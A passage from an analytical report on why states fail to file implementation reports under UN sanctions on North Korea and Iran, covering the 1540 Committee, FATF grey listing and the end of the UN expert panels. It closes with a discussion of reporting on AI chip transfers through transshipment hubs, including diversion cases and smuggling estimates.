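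Both positions are reasonable, because the likely reason for a missing report changes over time. A government that misses one deadline may be busy. If it still sends nothing after years of reminders and offers of help, not reporting looks more like a choice.

Carisch and Rickard-Martin are right that a single missing report can't separate incapacity from unwillingness. A government's wider behaviour can do better, because each explanation predicts something different:

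| Explanation | Reports on other UN weapons demands | Likely response to help with drafting | Dealings with North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incapacity | Few or none | Accepts, and files if the help is sufficient | Any level |
| Irrelevance | Files when the subject matters at home | Files if the report is short enough | Few or none |
| Ties | Files normally | Delays, or files something vague | Substantial, often military |
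| Rejection | Files, except on sanctions it rejects | Declines, perhaps with a public objection | Any level |

### What reports under resolution 1540 show

The prediction about other reports is the easiest of these to check. By November 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent the 1540 Committee a first report. Horn Observer's *Somalia Fails to Submit Mandatory UNSCR Report* lists the other eight as Chad, Eswatini, The Gambia, Guinea, Mali, Mauritania, North Korea and Somalia.

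Of the 62 states that never reported on North Korea sanctions, at least 55 have reported under resolution 1540. Eight states are missing from the 1540 record, but one of them is North Korea, which is not among the 62, so at most seven of the 62 can be missing. If any of the other seven has reported on North Korea sanctions, the true number is higher than 55.

Since all seven are African, the figures for the other regions are exact:

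| Region | Never reported on North Korea, October 2022 | Of these, reported under resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 30 | At least 23 |
| Americas | 15 | 15 |
| Asia | 7 | 7 |
| Oceania | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **62** | **At least 55** |

Every non-reporting state in the Pacific and the Caribbean has therefore managed to write to a Security Council committee about its weapons controls, as have Iran and Syria.

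The seven African states missing from the 1540 record look more like cases of incapacity. Horn Observer describes Somalia's government as mainly confined to the capital. Mali asked for help with its report, and the committee's experts went there to assist with drafting, according to the 1540 Committee (2018). Mali had still not reported seven years later, but its request for help suggests that it probably isn't refusing on principle.

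### Objections to the comparison

The two counts come from different dates, October 2022 and November 2025, but 185 states had already reported under resolution 1540 by March 2022, when the 1540 Committee announced Mozambique's first report. An earlier pair of counts gives a similar result. In late 2014, 20 states, including North Korea itself, had not reported under resolution 1540, according to a UN Security Council meeting record. The following April, 94 states had never reported on the North Korea sanctions, so at least 75 of them (80%) had already sent a 1540 report.

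A more serious objection is that states have had two decades of help with their 1540 reports. According to the same meeting record, Malawi's first report resulted directly from a committee visit. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025) describes further letters to the last eight states and meetings with several of them. Some of the 55 might never have reported without such attention.

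Still, most states reported before much of this help was available. Only 59 met the first deadline in October 2004 (International Peace Institute, 2012), but the 1540 Committee (2006) had received 129 first reports by April 2006, two years after Resolution 1540. By contrast, only 81 states had reported on North Korea by 2010, four years after the first resolution on that country.

The International Peace Institute's figures also imply that at least 38 of the 62 had sent a report under resolution 1540 by April 2011. Only 24 states, including North Korea, had not reported by then. Even if the other 23 all belong to the 62, along with South Sudan, which joined the UN later that year, that leaves 38 that had reported.

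Help with a report can supply a deadline as well as skills, because a visit from New York gives a ministry a date by which it has to think about the subject. If Malawi needed only the deadline, its problem was more a lack of motive than a lack of ability. The meeting record doesn't show whether that was the case.

A state needs only one report, on any of the eight North Korea resolutions, to leave the list of 62, so the fair comparison is with one 1540 report. The comparison does not show that these states could report on all eight resolutions. The 1540 record gives little reason to think they could, because the 185 states have sent 539 reports between them, an average of fewer than three each in about two decades.

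The best objection is that a government with weak laws can write a 1540 report more easily than a report on North Korea. In its *Guidelines for Reporting*, the 1540 Committee asks for steps that states "have taken or intend to take", so a government with no export-control law can describe its plans for one. The North Korea resolutions call for reports on what states have already done. This difference may well have discouraged some governments from reporting, particularly those that read the request literally. But at least 57 states without a comprehensive export-control law have reported on North Korea, and the North Korea sanctions committee has accepted very thin reports.

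Incapacity in the strict sense, where a government can't produce even one report on weapons controls, therefore explains at most seven of the 62 cases. A weaker form is still possible, in which a ministry can write one such report but not all those that UN bodies ask for. It then has to choose, and its interests affect the choice. Resolution 1540 came less than three years after the attacks of September 2001 and dealt with terrorism, which many governments worried about. The reports it called for also concerned a state's own laws rather than its relations with one distant country. Governments with little interest in North Korea would be expected to skip the report on it, so the filing record fits low interest among most of the 62, though it can't by itself exclude political refusal.

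### Rich islands, fragile states and Bangladesh

The seven high-income states that have never reported on North Korea are all island states: Nauru in the Pacific, Seychelles in the Indian Ocean, and five in or near the Caribbean (Barbados, Trinidad and Tobago, the Bahamas, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Antigua and Barbuda). Low interest is the more likely explanation for the missing reports, because all seven have submitted a 1540 report. Atwood and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that the particular vulnerabilities of small island states affect their ability to report. They have a point, because a tiny country can have a high income per person and still have a small foreign ministry.

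The records of two other well-run states support this reading. Iceland is among the least fragile countries in the world, but it has reported on only two North Korea resolutions. Uruguay has reported on three. Neither has an obvious reason to refuse, and Iceland is unlikely to lack the capacity to report.

Some very fragile states have done much better. Sudan ranked seventh on the 2022 Fragile States Index and Eritrea eighteenth, yet both have reported on all eight resolutions. Neither had reported on anything by April 2015. Iraq, the eleventh most fragile state in 2016, has sent all its reports on North Korea since that year. Most of the 49 most fragile states have never reported, but these three show that even a government in serious trouble can report if it wants to.

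Sudan and Eritrea may have wanted to look cooperative because they were under UN arms embargoes themselves. Iran was in a similar position but had sent no report by April 2015. Being under UN sanctions can evidently make a government either more or less willing to report, so a sanctioned state that doesn't report isn't necessarily refusing to.

Bangladesh is the hardest case to explain. The sanctions are clearly relevant to a country with one of the world's hundred largest container ports. It has the necessary skills, because it has reported on the Iran sanctions and under resolution 1540. Political refusal is unlikely, since Bangladesh acted quickly to stop a North Korean violation.

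The most likely explanation is that Bangladesh takes the sanctions seriously but not the report. Its customs officers can stop a shipment without the foreign ministry reporting to the UN committee. Low interest may therefore mean that an island government sees no point in the sanctions, or that a port state enforces them but sees no point in telling the committee.

A very short form might help to separate these groups. If the committee asked only whether a state had any trade, companies or military contracts connected with North Korea, a government with none could answer in an afternoon. A government protecting its ties would have to admit them, lie or stay silent. If it stayed silent, it could less easily blame the workload.

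### Violations that nobody reported on Iran

States can also stay silent about a particular violation. According to the final report of the Iran panel's latest one-year mandate, which Fox News described in June 2015, no country had reported a violation of the arms embargo. The panel noted a "drastic reduction in reporting and information-sharing" by governments and suggested that they might have made a political decision to avoid any "negative impact" on the nuclear negotiations with Iran, which had a deadline of 30 June.

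The panel also gave an innocent explanation, that Iran might have been trying to buy fewer banned goods. Some of the panel's own evidence counts against this:

- Some governments told the panel that Iran's attempts to get round the bans were basically unchanged.
- Photographs and press reports placed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general under a UN travel ban, in Iraq, Syria and Lebanon, but no state had reported his travel.
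- Iran's foreign minister and the president of Iraq's Kurdistan region had both confirmed Iranian deliveries of military equipment to Iraq.

This shows that states failed to report some violations. The panel's suggestion that they did so for the sake of the talks is plausible for some governments but unproven. Iraq, for instance, was fighting Islamic State and had its own reasons to keep quiet about Iranian weapons. Some states also continued to give the panel information. Britain told it in April 2015 about an active Iranian nuclear procurement network, and another state described an attempt to buy compressors that January.

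If it is right, these governments kept cases to themselves because they thought publicity would endanger the agreement the sanctions were meant to bring about. They could do this while fully supporting the sanctions, so their motive was different from irrelevance, ties with Iran or rejection of the sanctions. Incapacity was not the cause either, since a government must detect a violation before it can decide to withhold it.

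Withheld incident reports are also much harder to notice than missing implementation reports. The committee can list the states that owe it an implementation report and remind them, but it can't ask about a seizure it doesn't know happened.

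## What has been done to obtain reports, and what happened when monitoring broke down

UN bodies have mostly tried to get more reports by repeating their requests and making reporting easier. States sent many more reports on North Korea after 2015, though it is doubtful how much these efforts contributed. Since 2024, vetoes and blocked appointments have left the UN with no working panel of experts on either country.

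### Letters, a template and a target list

In its 2015 final report, the panel of experts wrote that it had sent 95 reminder letters to states that had filed nothing on North Korea. According to GAO, the letters stressed the importance of reporting and offered the panel's help. GAO still counted 94 non-reporting states that April, so the letters had almost no immediate effect. By October 2022, more than seven years later, 62 states had still not reported, about two-thirds of those that had received letters. The other third may have reported for reasons unrelated to the letters. The panel seems to have written to every non-reporting state, so there is no group without a letter to compare them with.

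The checklist template helps governments that are willing to report but unsure what to write. The committee had issued it by May 2015, when almost half of all states had never reported, so it was not enough on its own. Reports also still contained stock phrases, because a government could meet the requirement to report by ticking every box without explaining anything.

A committee member told GAO that the committee had a list of 25 to 30 states where outreach was most likely to improve reporting. Targeting these states is a sensible use of limited staff time, but it favours states that are nearly ready to report over those whose ports or banks matter most to North Korea. Between April 2015 and October 2022, 32 states filed for the first time, slightly more than were on the list. GAO did not name the listed states, so we cannot tell how many of the 32 were on it.

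The committee and the panel also gave states limited help with their reports, but only on request. A ministry with nobody working on sanctions is unlikely to ask. Some governments may also have been wary of the panel, whose main job was to investigate violations. A government that had hired North Korean instructors, for example, might have avoided asking the panel for advice because the panel was looking for such contracts.

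The United States had offered some countries technical help with sanctions and non-proliferation, but State Department officials could not tell GAO how much of it was meant to help them produce reports. GAO recommended that the department work with the Security Council to arrange help for states with their reports, and the department agreed.

Congress went further in the North Korea Sanctions and Policy Enhancement Act of February 2016. It required the administration to draw up a strategy for better enforcement of the UN sanctions, including by getting more countries to report and helping them with export controls, border security and customs. The strategy also called for a list of target countries, chosen because better enforcement there would reduce the threat from North Korea. That criterion is better than the committee's for stopping evasion, but it probably produces fewer reports for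 the same effort.

### Why reports increased after 2016

About 68% of the 670 reports on North Korea arrived after 2016, according to Atwood and colleagues. That share probably includes reports from 2016 itself, because the remainder, about 214, is close to the number states had filed by April 2015.

Much of the increase came from the Council asking for more. In the table below, an answer means one state's report on one resolution, so a combined report on three resolutions counts as three.

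| | April 2015 | October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolutions asking for reports | 3 | 8 |
| Answers due from 192 states | 576 | 1,536 |
| Answers received | 209 | 765 |
| Share received | 36% | 50% |

If states had kept answering 36% of requests, the committee would have had about 557 answers by October 2022. The five new resolutions therefore account for about 350 of the 556 additional answers, or a little over 60%. The other 200 or so came from states answering a larger share of the Council's requests, including some that were already years old. According to regional counts by Atwood and colleagues, 111 states had reported on resolution 1718 by 2022, up from 92 in 2015.

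Some of this catching up was a side effect of the new requests, since a government that has gathered its laws for a report on a 2016 resolution can mention the 2006 one in the same document with little extra work. But this doesn't explain why 32 governments that had ignored three requests began to respond at all.

North Korea's nuclear tests may explain why more states reported. It carried out its fourth test in January 2016, its fifth that September and its sixth and largest in September 2017, and it tested two intercontinental missiles in July 2017. But a single test had not been enough before. Resolution 2094 followed the third test, in 2013, and only 37 states had reported on it after 25 months. Resolution 2270 followed the fourth, and 111 states had reported on it after 33 months. Three tests in 20 months may have alarmed governments more than one did, but the resolution adopted after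 the largest test drew fewer reports than either of the two resolutions from 2016.

The timing is consistent with American pressure, since the sanctions act became law two weeks before the Council adopted resolution 2270. Pressure could also explain why Sudan began reporting. In 2017 Sudan was trying to get American sanctions lifted, and the United States wanted it to end its arms dealings with North Korea. But much of this diplomacy took place in private, and the nuclear tests could explain the timing equally well.

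The small-arms ban in resolution 2270 may also have mattered, since 17 of the 32 new reporting states were African. Most likely, the extra resolutions produced most of the additional reports, while the new reporting states responded to some mixture of alarm, lobbying and a more direct interest in small arms. The figures don't show how much each contributed.

### The reports on workers sent home

The improvement did not extend to the reports on North Korean workers sent home, the first of which were due in March 2019. Atwood and colleagues quote a passage in which the panel called that year's 37 midterm reports uneven. These were almost certainly the reports on workers, which would mean that only 19% of the 192 states that owed one had sent it. By comparison, 66 states had sent a general report on the same resolution by the end of 2018.

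This gives little reason to expect that shorter questions would bring more replies. The Council used binding language, set a fixed date and asked about one subject. A state without North Korean workers could have answered in a sentence. Many such states probably assumed that they had nothing to report, so the committee could not distinguish them from states that still had workers and preferred not to say so.

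### How the 1540 Committee works around thin reports

The committee for resolution 1540, which has first reports from all but eight UN members, depends less on what governments choose to write. A group of experts fills in a matrix for each state, in roughly this order:

1. They take whatever the state has reported.
2. They add its published laws and official information that it has given to other international bodies.
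3. For each obligation, from securing materials to controlling exports and transit, they record whether the state has a law and whether it has penalties for breaking it.
4. The state can comment on the draft and correct it.

Some of a state's measures can therefore be identified even if it doesn't report. Namibia's 2014 act on proliferation would have appeared in such a matrix three years before Namibia mentioned it to the North Korea committee. Experts on North Korea could have used other published texts, such as Pakistan's orders on the sanctions, in much the same way.

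The method works best for laws. An expert in New York can read a customs law but can't see whether officers open containers. Legislation also doesn't show whether a country has met some requirements of the North Korea sanctions, such as closing a joint venture.

The 1540 Committee also asks each state to name a point of contact, so that questions can go directly to an official who knows the subject. Otherwise they go to the state's mission in New York, where diplomats change every few years and may not know which ministry to ask.

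Requests for help also follow a set procedure. A state describes what it needs, and the committee passes the request to governments and organisations that have offered assistance. The committee has no large fund of its own, so a request succeeds only if a provider is interested. Direct help from the committee and its experts has also had varied results, as Malawi and Mali show.

Governments accept all this partly because it has few consequences for them. The committee describes the matrix as a reference tool, not a measure of compliance. A state with many empty cells can expect an offer of training but no penalty.

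### Peer review with consequences

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, takes a tougher approach. Its Recommendation 7 requires countries to freeze without delay the assets of people and companies that the Security Council has listed over weapons proliferation. The FATF and its regional partner bodies cover about 200 countries and territories.

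Officials from other countries carry out each FATF assessment. They study the laws, then visit for about two weeks to question ministries, supervisors and banks. They grade the law separately from how well it works in practice, whereas the UN reports seldom separate implementation from enforcement. The members then debate the draft and publish it. The country can't avoid a bad grade by staying silent, because it has to demonstrate that its system works and the assessors write the report regardless.

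The FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. Foreign banks then examine the country's payments more closely or stop dealing with some of its banks, which makes ordinary trade slower and more expensive. The government has to complete an agreed action plan before the FATF will take the country off the list.

The FATF had more leverage over the United Arab Emirates than the 1718 Committee did. The Emirates suffered no penalty for failing to report on three of the eight North Korea resolutions. In March 2022 the FATF put it on the grey list, with an action plan that included identifying and combating the evasion of UN sanctions. The Emirates worked on the plan more urgently than it had responded to any reminder from the Committee, and it got off the list in February 2024.

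Still, this model has limits. Recommendation 7 covers money, so a country could pass even if its customs service never finds a banned transducer. Countries are rarely put on the grey list for weak controls on proliferation finance alone. The threat of listing has not made such controls common either, since countries score worst on proliferation finance in the Peddling Peril Index. Listing can also hurt poor countries most, because their banks have few alternatives if a foreign partner leaves.

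The Security Council could not easily copy the FATF's grey list. Its sanctions committees need the consent of all 15 members to act, while banks respond to the grey list without waiting for their governments to agree.

### The end of the North Korea panel

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel's mandate, which ended a month later. Russia had reported on every North Korea resolution, but this did not mean that it supported independent monitoring.

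The 1718 Committee still receives reports, such as Qatar's in 2024, and states still have a duty to file them. But the panel used to send the reminder letters, track which states had filed and offer help with reports, and nobody now has those tasks.

Eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the panel's investigations. They are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US, partners reaffirm N. Korea denuclearization goal, back sanctions enforcement* (2026) describes a statement that they and the European Union issued on 28 October 2026. In it, they cited the team's findings on North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, its IT workers and its labourers abroad, and urged all UN members, particularly the Council's permanent members, to apply the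 sanctions in full.

The team can publish what the old UN panel could not, because its eleven like-minded governments can agree more easily on a report about Russian arms deals. According to GAO, the UN panel had eight members in 2015, including a Chinese and a Russian expert. The panel worked under a committee in which both countries could block action.

The same composition makes the team's findings easier to dismiss, because all its members are governments with their own sanctions policies. The team also has no mandate from the Council, so other states have no UN obligation to answer its letters. None of the 11 members is in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, which contain 45 of the 62 non-reporting states. The team may find out what North Korean companies are doing in those states, but it is badly placed to persuade their governments to report.

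### Whether the Iran sanctions came back

Monitoring of the Iran sanctions broke down over the more basic question of whether the sanctions exist. Resolution 2231 ended the earlier UN sanctions as part of the 2015 nuclear agreement. It also let a party to the agreement complain to the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them off. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, since any permanent member could block that resolution and bring the sanctions back.

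France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent such a complaint in August 2025. On 19 September, four Council members (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) voted to keep the sanctions off, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations. Russia and China then proposed extending resolution 2231 to allow more time for diplomacy. That draft also failed, by four votes to nine (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*).

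The two sides restated their legal positions at a Council meeting in June 2026, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026). France argued that the three governments had followed paragraphs 11 and 12 of resolution 2231 exactly. It said that the vote of 19 September brought back six resolutions, including the four that call for reports, and that Article 25 of the Charter obliges every state to apply them.

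Russia replied that the August letter was not a valid complaint because the three governments had themselves violated the agreement and had not first taken the matter through its dispute procedure. On this view, the September vote had no legal effect, resolution 2231 expired as planned on 18 October 2025, and the 1737 Committee has not existed since 2015. China added that the Council had never reached a consensus on whether the three governments were entitled to use the procedure.

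China's point is weaker, because the procedure did not require consensus. The complaining state only had to believe that Iran's failure was significant, and the sanctions returned unless the Council decided otherwise.

Russia's claim about prior violations has more legal support. In its Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice accepted the principle that a party that disowns or fails to fulfil its own obligations can't keep the rights it claims under the same relationship. But someone would have to decide whether the Europeans had broken the agreement first, which they deny. France told the Council that European countries had done everything possible to keep applying their part while Iran violated its commitments from 2019. The text of resolution 2231 favours the Europeans, but no court has ruled on the dispute.

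### A committee that cannot meet

Most Council members treat the 1737 Committee as restored, but it needs the consent of China and Russia, which deny that it exists. The dispute also kept the Council from agreeing on who would chair its subsidiary bodies in 2026. According to Security Council Report's March note *Iran* (2026), the United States therefore acted as the committee's chair during its month as Council president. It drafted the report that the committee must submit to the Council every 90 days, but China and Russia blocked the report. The United States still held the briefing, after the Council voted 11 to two to adopt the agenda, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining.

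Colombia tried again in June, with the same result. A second note by Security Council Report describes what the Colombian draft contained:

- the committee had held no meetings since September 2025;
- it had received 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, four more than by March, and had objected to none;
- it had not approved an American proposal to update the sanctions list;
- it had not approved the eight people whom the UN Secretariat had proposed for the panel of experts.

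The exemption requests went through, apparently because China and Russia didn't formally object to them, although they wrote in each case that they didn't recognise the committee or consider themselves bound by the sanctions. By contrast, their opposition was enough to stop a decision on the list and the panel.

These requests are also the best evidence that some governments act as if the sanctions apply. A state that wants to release frozen money has a practical reason to write to the committee, as sellers of fuel to North Korea did.

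By September 2026 the committee still had not met, and China and Russia had blocked its report for a fourth quarter, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The committee can continue like this indefinitely because it has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. But the panel's mandate was due to end later in September.

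Eleven members voted for a one-year extension proposed by the United States, but China and Russia vetoed it on 17 September. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* quotes the American envoy Jennifer Locetta, who warned that the Council was losing its "principal source of impartial, evidence-based reporting" on violations. The restored panel never had any members, so in practice the Council had already lost that source.

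### New reports on Iran

There is no public sign that any state has filed a new implementation report on Iran since the snapback. The two accounts by Security Council Report mention the exemption requests, the list and the panel, but no national reports. A state may still have filed one that the UN has not published.

Even governments that accept the snapback may not think they owe a new report. The deadlines in the four resolutions all passed between 2007 and 2010. If the old resolutions apply again, a state that reported in 2007 has arguably done what the Council asked, though its report may describe laws it has since replaced. The case for a duty to report is clearest for states that never reported on resolution 1737, the only one of the four with a binding reporting clause. Their reports would again be overdue, by almost two decades.

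The committee could remove the doubt by asking every state for an update, but China and Russia would have to agree. For now, a missing report on Iran is even harder to interpret than before. The government may be overworked, uninterested or protecting its trade, and it can now also say that two permanent members of the Council consider the whole series void.

The dispute also covers arms transfers, which a working panel would investigate. On 1 October 2026 the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, told the General Assembly that Iran had exported arms to Russia, Venezuela and African countries, and that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports his announcement that the United States would push for an independent multilateral panel to monitor the sanctions. Russia's ambassador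 replied that Moscow would keep opposing the attempt to reimpose sanctions.

France had already promised to study ways of enforcing the sanctions, and NDTV mentions a team on the North Korean model as one possibility. In November the G7 countries reaffirmed that they would fully apply the restored sanctions, according to *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. No such team had visibly begun work by then. If one does, it will be able to investigate arms shipments, but governments that reject the snapback will have no more reason to send their reports to it than to the committee.

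## AI chips in transshipment states

There is no UN regime for AI compute, and no treaty requires states to report on AI chips, but researchers have proposed systems that would depend on such reports. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, sketches how governments could verify limits on training large AI models. The scheme includes tracking chips from the factory onwards so that nobody can build up an unrecorded stock. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, discusses an international registry to which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an AI chip.

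Companies would supply much of the data for a registry like this. But a reseller in a free port answers to the law of the place where it trades, so governments would still have to impose the duty at home. A simple version would oblige each state to:

- license the export, re-export and transit of advanced AI chips;
- record the chips that enter, leave or pass through, with the sender and the recipient;
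- report the totals and destinations to an international body at fixed intervals.

These reports would resemble the fuel reports on North Korea more than general implementation reports, because a monitor could add up the figures and compare them across states. If two reporting states both report a transfer honestly, it appears as an export in one state's report and an import in the other's.

An AI compute regime would have to specify the unit in which states report chips. In the fuel reports, governments declared tons when the limit was in barrels, and chip reports would be prone to the same confusion. A customs officer counts boxes, but one server may hold eight chips and one large rack 72, and a new chip can do the work of several old ones.

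### What a silent hub costs

Suppose a maker ships 10,000 chips to a hub, H. Firms in H install 6,000 of them and re-export the rest, 2,500 to country J and 1,500 to country K. The maker's government reports the original export. Chips count as unaccounted for if no state has reported holding them.

| States that don't report | Chips unaccounted for | What monitors can still work out |
|---|---|---|
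| None | 0 | Where all 10,000 are |
| K | 1,500 | H's records show that they went to K |
| J | 2,500 | H's records show that they went to J |
| H | 6,000 | J and K received 4,000 |
| H and K | 7,500 | J received 2,500; the rest could be anywhere |

If only K fails to report, monitors can't account for 1,500 chips, but they know which government to ask. If H also fails to report, they can't account for 7,500 chips and can't tell whether those are in H, in K or in another country that nobody has mentioned.

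Part of this difference comes from the invented numbers, because H keeps most of the chips. Suppose H kept none, and sent 8,500 to J and 1,500 to K. If K did not report, 1,500 chips would be missing whether or not H reported, but H's report would still show that they went to K. A silent hub therefore hides both the chips it keeps and where it sent the rest, while a silent endpoint hides only its own stock.

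H could also report truthfully and still leave a gap. Many ports have free zones, where goods can arrive and leave without formally entering the country. If H thought it had to count only the chips that cleared customs, it would report 6,000 imports and no re-exports. With no report from K, monitors would again be missing 1,500 chips and wouldn't know where to look.

An earlier study of arms embargoes reached a similar view of hubs. According to Atwood and colleagues, who cite it, the study found that an embargo's effectiveness depends mainly on a few kinds of state, including transit and transshipment states, arms suppliers, the target's neighbours and the Council's permanent members.

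### Diversion through third countries in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence on how AI chips move through hubs comes from American export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send advanced chips to China, and the American company Nvidia designs most of these chips. For more than two years, companies in places such as Singapore could still buy them without a licence, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. A buyer in China who couldn't get a licence therefore had a reason to look for a supplier in Southeast Asia.

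These controls are one country's policy, and a hub that ignores them breaks no international obligation. The policy also changes. HeadTopics reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 the Trump administration approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies. An AI compute regime might set different restrictions, but the trade routes would probably be much the same.

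| Case | Third country | Quantity | Status of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | Thailand | About $2.5 billion sold to a Bangkok company | US indictment; one guilty plea, one plea of not guilty |
| Megaspeed | Singapore, Malaysia | About 50,000 chips not located | Criminal investigation; no charges announced |
| Servers in a Taiwanese indictment | Taiwan | 74 of 130 servers allegedly entered China | Indictment of nine people, August 2026 |
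| Rack found in Shanghai | Malaysia | 72 chips | Traced by the assembler to a Malaysian buyer |
| Shipments in trade records | Vietnam, India, Malaysia | 50 shipments, about $13.4 million | Researchers' reading of trade data |
| Seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport | Malaysia | 102 servers, about $25 million | Stopped by customs |

The largest case concerns people connected with Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, describes sales of some $2.5 billion to the Bangkok company, supposedly for AI infrastructure in Thailand. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, the indictment alleges that most of the buyer's orders went on to China, but it explicitly says so only of servers worth $510 million, in April and May 2025. A co-founder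 of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty and a Taiwanese broker has pleaded guilty, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia.

Megaspeed is a cloud company based in Singapore. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg investigation which found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so may be in China, in storage or at a site Nvidia did not count. American agents inspected the company with Singaporean police in June 2025, and Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the official statement on the case announced no charges. In November 2026 the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries.

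The Shanghai rack is tiny by comparison, but it was actually found in China. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that assembled it, traced it by serial number to a customer in Malaysia that had legally received it as a sample in late 2025. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the customer had signed an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations.

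The data on the shipments in the fifth row come from C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks. The shipments average about $270,000 each, so they are probably a different kind of trade from the billion-dollar sales to a single firm. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and it thinks the true volume is almost certainly larger.

US prosecutors have brought other cases, and had charged 17 people in six investigations by the time of the Megaspeed statement. Engadget describes an arrest over servers holding chips worth $300 million, and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* mentions charges over 917 servers. Most of these allegations have yet to be proved in court.

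### Estimates of the total

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and a newer chip counts as more than one. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

It reached this figure in two ways. One starts with chips leaving legal supply chains:

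1. Add up the chips in public allegations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents.
2. Reduce the total for allegations that may be false and for chips that may never have reached China.
3. Increase it for smuggling that nobody has detected.

The estimate depends most on its last step, in which Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a middle value of 25%. If they have found 100,000 chips, the total would be 1 million at a 10% detection rate, 400,000 at 25%, and 125,000 at 80%. No one has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI relied partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

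The other method starts with sellers inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for deals that bypass them.

| Method | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion from legal supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale inside China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
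| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The two methods agree, which is encouraging, but both ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap. The diversion figure also depends heavily on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the allegations. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. If none did, the total in the public allegations would fall by almost 40%.

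Other estimates are of a similar size. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk's builds on the one from CNAS, which also inspired Epoch AI's resale method. An error in the CNAS figures for Chinese sellers would therefore affect all three.

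Customs records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, which is $3.2 billion more than the $0.6 billion of server exports to China that Malaysia recorded.

Such mismatches can have innocent causes. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they think the goods are going. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could therefore appear as Malaysian in China's figures and as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. Also, not every server contains restricted chips. Still, a gap this large warrants questions, and it came to light only because both governments had published figures. A chip-reporting duty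 would allow the same comparison between every pair of reporting states, using figures for chips rather than for the broad category of servers.

### Eight hubs

The table below compares eight places that chips pass through or might pass through. Taiwan is one of the main places where companies assemble AI servers. The figures on North Korea come mostly from Atwood and colleagues and run to October 2022. For Thailand, GAO's appendix lists two resolutions by April 2015, and a 2018 note by Thailand adds resolution 2397. The law column shows what national statutes cover on paper.

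| Hub | North Korea resolutions reported on, of eight | Transit and re-export in law | National rule on AI chips | New US licence rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 8 | Both | Reported, details unclear | Yes |
| Malaysia | 8 | Transit yes; re-export disputed | Permit since 2025 for chips of US origin | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | Both, under a 2021 law | – | Yes, except for preapproved entities |
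| Thailand | At least 3 | Both, under a 2019 act | – | Yes |
| Vietnam | 8 | Both, under a 2025 decree | – | Not named |
| India | Probably at least 1 | Both | – | Not named |
| Indonesia | Probably at least 1 | Apparently no general law on dual-use goods | – | Yes |
| Taiwan | Not a UN member | Both | Reported, details unclear | Not named |

(A dash means that the country has no well-known rule of its own on AI chips. The entries for India and Indonesia assume that Bangladesh is the only Asian state with a big port that never reported.)

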